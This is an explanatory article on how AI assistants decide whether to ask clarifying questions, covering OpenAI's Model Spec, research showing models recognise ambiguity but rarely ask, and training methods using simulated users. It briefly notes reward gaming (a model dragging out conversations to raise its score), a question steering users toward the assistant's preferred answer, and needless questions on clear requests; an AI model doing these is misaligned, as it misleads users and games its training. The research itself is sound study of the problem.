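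## How assistants are instructed and trained to choose

Suitability rules rarely apply to general chatbots, so the companies that build them mostly decide when an assistant should ask. They write instructions describing the behaviour they want, but training, which rewards some replies over others, can teach a model habits that conflict with those instructions.

### OpenAI's guideline

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its instructions for its models in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the defaults in the first version, from 2024. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the February 2025 wording as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate".

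In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explained what "appropriate" meant. The model should weigh how bad a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question, which is the value-of-information rule without numbers. It should first try to fill the gap from context, files or the web. If it is still unsure, it should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help. It should ask first only if a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear. OpenAI also advised replacing trivial questions with stated assumptions that the user can correct.

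The Spec includes examples of good and bad responses:

| Request | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and shared memories | Write a generic card |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may mean another | Ask which Rochester |
| The roster of "the Giants" | Ask which team, or rely on a saved note that the user follows San Francisco | Assume San Francisco without evidence |
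| What the pill in a blurry photo is for | Ask for the name of the medicine | Guess that it is ibuprofen |

The Rochester and Giants requests seem similar because both have a few possible meanings and a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds. Presumably the difference is that OpenAI thought one Rochester much more likely than the other, while several teams called the Giants have many fans. The model has to estimate for itself how likely each meaning is.

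None of these examples involves advice that depends on the user's circumstances. In the closest example, elsewhere in the Spec, a user who is fed up with their job wants a resignation letter for tomorrow. In the good response, the model recalls that the user's priorities were a steady income and saving for a home, and points out that quitting without another job could delay the purchase. Because the model names the goal it is relying on, a user who has since bought the home can correct the model, but the drawback is that the user still doesn't have a letter.

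OpenAI left most of the decision about the savings question to the model's judgement. Its Model Spec has no equivalent of FINRA's list of facts a broker must try to learn, so the model has to work out that debts and timing matter. OpenAI also told the model to assume that users generally have the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person. This assumption avoids silly questions about Rochester, but it is a poor way to decide how much a grandmother wants to leave to her grandchildren.

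Another default discouraged the model from expressing its uncertainty as a percentage unless someone asked for one. In the loan example, the assistant would therefore say that investing will "probably" beat repaying the loan. A user might take that to mean a 90% chance, when the calculation gave 57%.

The advice on asking was also only a guideline, the Spec's lowest level of authority, which a user can override just by sounding impatient. The February 2025 version contained a higher-ranking rule to provide information without giving regulated advice. That rule could lead a model not to ask about someone's debts if it classifies such questions as a step towards regulated advice.

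### Conversations and automated tasks

OpenAI encouraged clarifying questions only when a person is there to answer. If a program will read the output, the model should produce exactly what the developer requested, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. A question in place of the expected data could make the program fail.

In one example, a developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript, with only code in the reply. Asking where the code will run counts as a violation. The approved answer assumes a common environment, Node.js, and states this assumption in a code comment to keep to the requested format.

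If a budgeting app requests only a single number from the model for the share to hold in stocks, the response has no room for such a comment. Even a model that follows the Spec perfectly would give users the number without stating the assumption behind it. The app's developer could add a field for assumptions or give the model a separate function for asking questions, as another of OpenAI's examples does.

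For longer tasks that involve real actions, OpenAI wanted the model and user to agree in advance on what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must pause. For example, before booking a business trip to London, the model lists the dates, the hotel's area, a $4,000 budget and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights. It then asks for corrections and permission to start, which the user can give in a single reply. OpenAI warned that people asked to confirm every trivial step could learn to approve everything automatically. This warning fits the evidence that people readily keep defaults.

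### The 2026 revision and Anthropic's constitution

OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version is organised around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

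Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the likely meanings if it can, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. One change is that users can now explicitly override the rule on limiting side effects, such as spending money or deleting files.

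The revision is clearer about value judgements. It warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. Under this instruction, an assistant can tell a retiree that spending more now would leave less for her daughter, but it shouldn't quietly choose the balance for her.

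The new guidance on memory fits less well with stating assumptions. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should use information about the user without overgeneralising, and should do so silently or naturally where possible. That is fine for a favourite baseball team, but if the model silently applies an old note about long-term investing, the user can't see the assumption and so can't correct it.

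Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. It is easier to check transcripts against a rule, such as asking questions only in live conversations, than against a description of good character. But the description may help more with requests nobody anticipated, which are common in personal advice.

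Published instructions describe intended behaviour, and models don't always follow them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Recognizing ambiguity without raising it

An assistant might fail to ask because it doesn't notice that anything is missing, or because it notices and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Knowing but Not Showing*, using 1,000 factual questions from an existing dataset, 575 of which were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

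Ten models took two tests with the same questions. In one, they had to say whether each question was ambiguous. In the other, they simply had to answer it, and another model, GPT-5 nano, checked whether the reply included a clarifying question. The table shows the results for six of the ten.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions |
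|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often know a question is ambiguous but don't show it. The gap between the first and last columns is large, but the middle column suggests that "know" is too strong for some models. Qwen2.5 14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as it did ambiguous ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. If GPT-4.1 had asked about every question it called ambiguous, it would have asked about half of the clear ones. The instruction to answer probably also discouraged some clarifying questions.

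Compared with people, the models more often identified ambiguity caused by names shared by several people or things, and less often ambiguity caused by a missing scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent or a single battle. Missing scope was also the most common omission in the requests to research agents that Wen and colleagues studied.

The researchers repeated both tests with relevant Wikipedia passages added to the prompt. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but no model asked more often, and most asked less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models took the passages as a sign that they could answer the question.

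This drop looks worse in the paper's figures than the paper suggests. For nine of the ten models, the gap between the first two columns widened when the passages were present, so these models became better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, yet they still asked less. An assistant with access to someone's bank accounts and old conversations might likewise become more willing to answer without becoming more willing to ask.

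These are mostly older models, and the exact rates are out of date. The newer GPT-5.4 asked more often in Wen and colleagues' study of research agents, but the tasks were different and it still did not mention most gaps.

### Why training can discourage questions

After a language model's initial training on text, developers usually train it further on human judgements. People compare replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

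If people judge only a single reply, a question is at a disadvantage because its benefit comes later. In the savings example, suppose raters score each reply by how well the user would do if the conversation ended there. Recommending the stock fund scores 70. A question gives no advice, so the user leaves the money in a savings account, which is worth 66. If answering takes effort worth 5 points, the question scores 61, which is lower than the recommendation. But if raters wait for the user's answer and the advice that follows, the question scores 94 − 5 = 89, which is well above the recommendation.

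Conditional answers avoid this disadvantage because they are complete in a single message. If 80% of the people who will soon need their money notice and apply the condition, the conditional answer scores about 89 immediately, before any deduction for the effort of reading it. Training on single replies should therefore discourage questions more than it discourages showing assumptions, although raters may prefer an answer that sounds more confident.

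Su and Cardie argue that training of this kind explains their results, because models learn not to express uncertainty when doing so earns no reward. They didn't test this by training a model. The results could also arise because much of the text that models learn from consists of answers, or because several of the models weren't good at recognizing ambiguity. The argument is still plausible, because single-reply scoring doesn't reward a question for the better advice it leads to.

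### Scoring the conversation that follows

One remedy is to let the conversation continue before scoring the question. Paying people for millions of practice conversations would be impractical, so researchers use language models to play the users. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* describes several earlier methods of this kind.

STaR-GATE (2024) trains a model on its own most useful conversations, in which it questions a simulated user. An "oracle" separately writes an ideal response for that user, and the method favours conversations that make the model more likely to produce that response. A question about debts, for example, would be kept in the training data if knowing the answer made the right advice more likely.

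Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) simulate several users who ask the same ambiguous question but mean different things. In the Annie example, one user might mean the 1982 film and another the 2014 film. Each simulated user answers the model's clarifying question, and the model then tries to answer that user's original question correctly. The researchers train the model to ask the clarifying question that best helps it do this for each user. "Which year's film?" would be a better question than "Do you mean the musical?", which would not distinguish the two films.

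CollabLLM (2025) extends the idea to longer conversations. Its reward combines how well the model does the task with how efficient and engaging the conversation is. Without the efficiency term, a model could earn a high score by dragging out the conversation. CollabLLM also includes a test with real users on open-ended writing tasks.

### Training with a limited number of questions

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, from October 2026, trains a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about pictures that people want an image generator to make. The method starts from a complete description and removes part of it, so the researchers know exactly what is missing:

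1. A language model splits a detailed description of a photograph into separate facts, such as the colour of a car, and hides between 1 and 15 of them.
2. Another model turns the remaining facts into a short request.
3. The assistant asks a simulated user one question for each hidden fact. The simulated user has the full description but answers only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes a final description, and a judge model calculates the share of hidden facts it contains.
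5. The assistant has 32 such conversations about each request, and training reinforces the ones that recovered more than the average.

The comparison with the average in step 5 matters because the assistant could guess some facts without asking. Those facts tend to appear in all 32 final descriptions, so they don't make any one conversation look better than the others.

Training raised the share of hidden facts the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% on requests it hadn't seen before. When it wasn't allowed to ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

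The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience and stop answering, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. But when both versions faced impatient simulated users, the new version recovered 65.9% of the hidden facts, while the version trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

The paper also reports a preregistered study in which 76 people completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a picture, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered questions from either the trained or the untrained assistant. They could answer up to 15 questions and stop whenever they liked.

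| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant's questions improved the image nearly twice as much, although both gains were small on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Participants answered fewer questions and finished sooner, but they read and wrote more words because the questions and answers were longer. The researchers didn't measure whether participants were happier with the images or found the process less tiring.

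Training produced better questions with less reasoning. The trained assistant generated about half as much text per round, counting its hidden reasoning. In the tests of REVOIR, extra reasoning did little to make an ordinary agent ask questions.

The study with real people tested which questions to ask but not whether to ask, because both assistants asked something at every turn until the participant stopped them. Training had also fixed the number of questions, so the trained assistants had never practised deciding whether to continue. When they could make that decision with simulated users, they generally stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

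### Needless questions

Developers who reward useful questions must also avoid training an assistant to ask every time. A test that contains only incomplete requests can't detect this problem, because an assistant that always asks scores as well as one that asks only when necessary. In the savings example, asking gains 24 − 5 = 19 points if the user hasn't mentioned timing and loses 5 points if they have. If 60% of requests already mention timing, always asking gains an average of 4.6 points, compared with 7.6 for asking only when timing is missing.

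Su and Cardie's test includes clear questions as well as ambiguous ones, which helps show whether a model asks for clarification when it's needed. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked more often than any other model in the test, but it did so on 5.4% of clear questions and 4.9% of ambiguous ones, so its requests weren't targeted at the ambiguous cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked less often overall but was much better at choosing when to ask, doing so on 0.2% of clear questions and 2.3% of ambiguous ones.

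Researchers can also discourage needless questions by limiting the number of questions or subtracting points for each one, as Dong and colleagues did. Both methods need a sensible limit or penalty. If the penalty is too high, the assistant goes back to answering without asking.

The system by Kaur and colleagues, which may ask only one question, also adds more to an answer when the user seems confused or at risk, and less when the request is narrow. With this system, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.73 out of 5 on medical requests, compared with 3.28 for an unaided GPT-4. On programming problems it scored 2.08, compared with 3.19 for GPT-4, so looking for unstated needs didn't make up for a weaker model there.

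OpenAI's examples include some clarifying questions that are marked as mistakes, such as the one about Rochester. But a few examples can't show how often a model should ask across millions of conversations. A developer could learn more by recording how often users skip a question, or how often their answer changes the advice.

### Advice without a reference answer

All these training methods need a way to score the result. For factual questions, researchers have a list of correct answers. In the picture study, participants could look at the target throughout the task. Someone deciding whether to spend their savings or leave the money to their children has no such target, and may not know what they want until they have thought about it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* acknowledges that people often delegate tasks when their preferences are uncertain or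 still changing.

The picture study also weighted every hidden detail equally during training. Weighting the details by importance made little difference to its results, but it could matter a lot in financial advice. With equal weights, an assistant that learned the name of a user's bank, their favourite budgeting app and their credit card's colour would score higher than one that learned only about the debt on the card.

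Rewarding user satisfaction at the end of a conversation wouldn't solve this, because a user may be satisfied with advice to do what they already wanted, or with a question that leads them to the answer the assistant prefers. These problems may not show up with simulated users, because their values are fixed in advance.

The method of hiding details could still be useful for advice. Researchers could start with a complete client profile, remove the debts or the date when the client needs the money, and score the assistant on whether its final advice fits the full profile. Financial experts would probably agree on most of those cases. They wouldn't agree on how much a widow should spend and leave to her daughter, but a test could still check whether the assistant raised the subject and whether its advice changed with her answer. The test would also have to include people for whom inheritance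 is irrelevant, such as a 25-year-old saving for a car, or the assistant might learn to ask them about it too.
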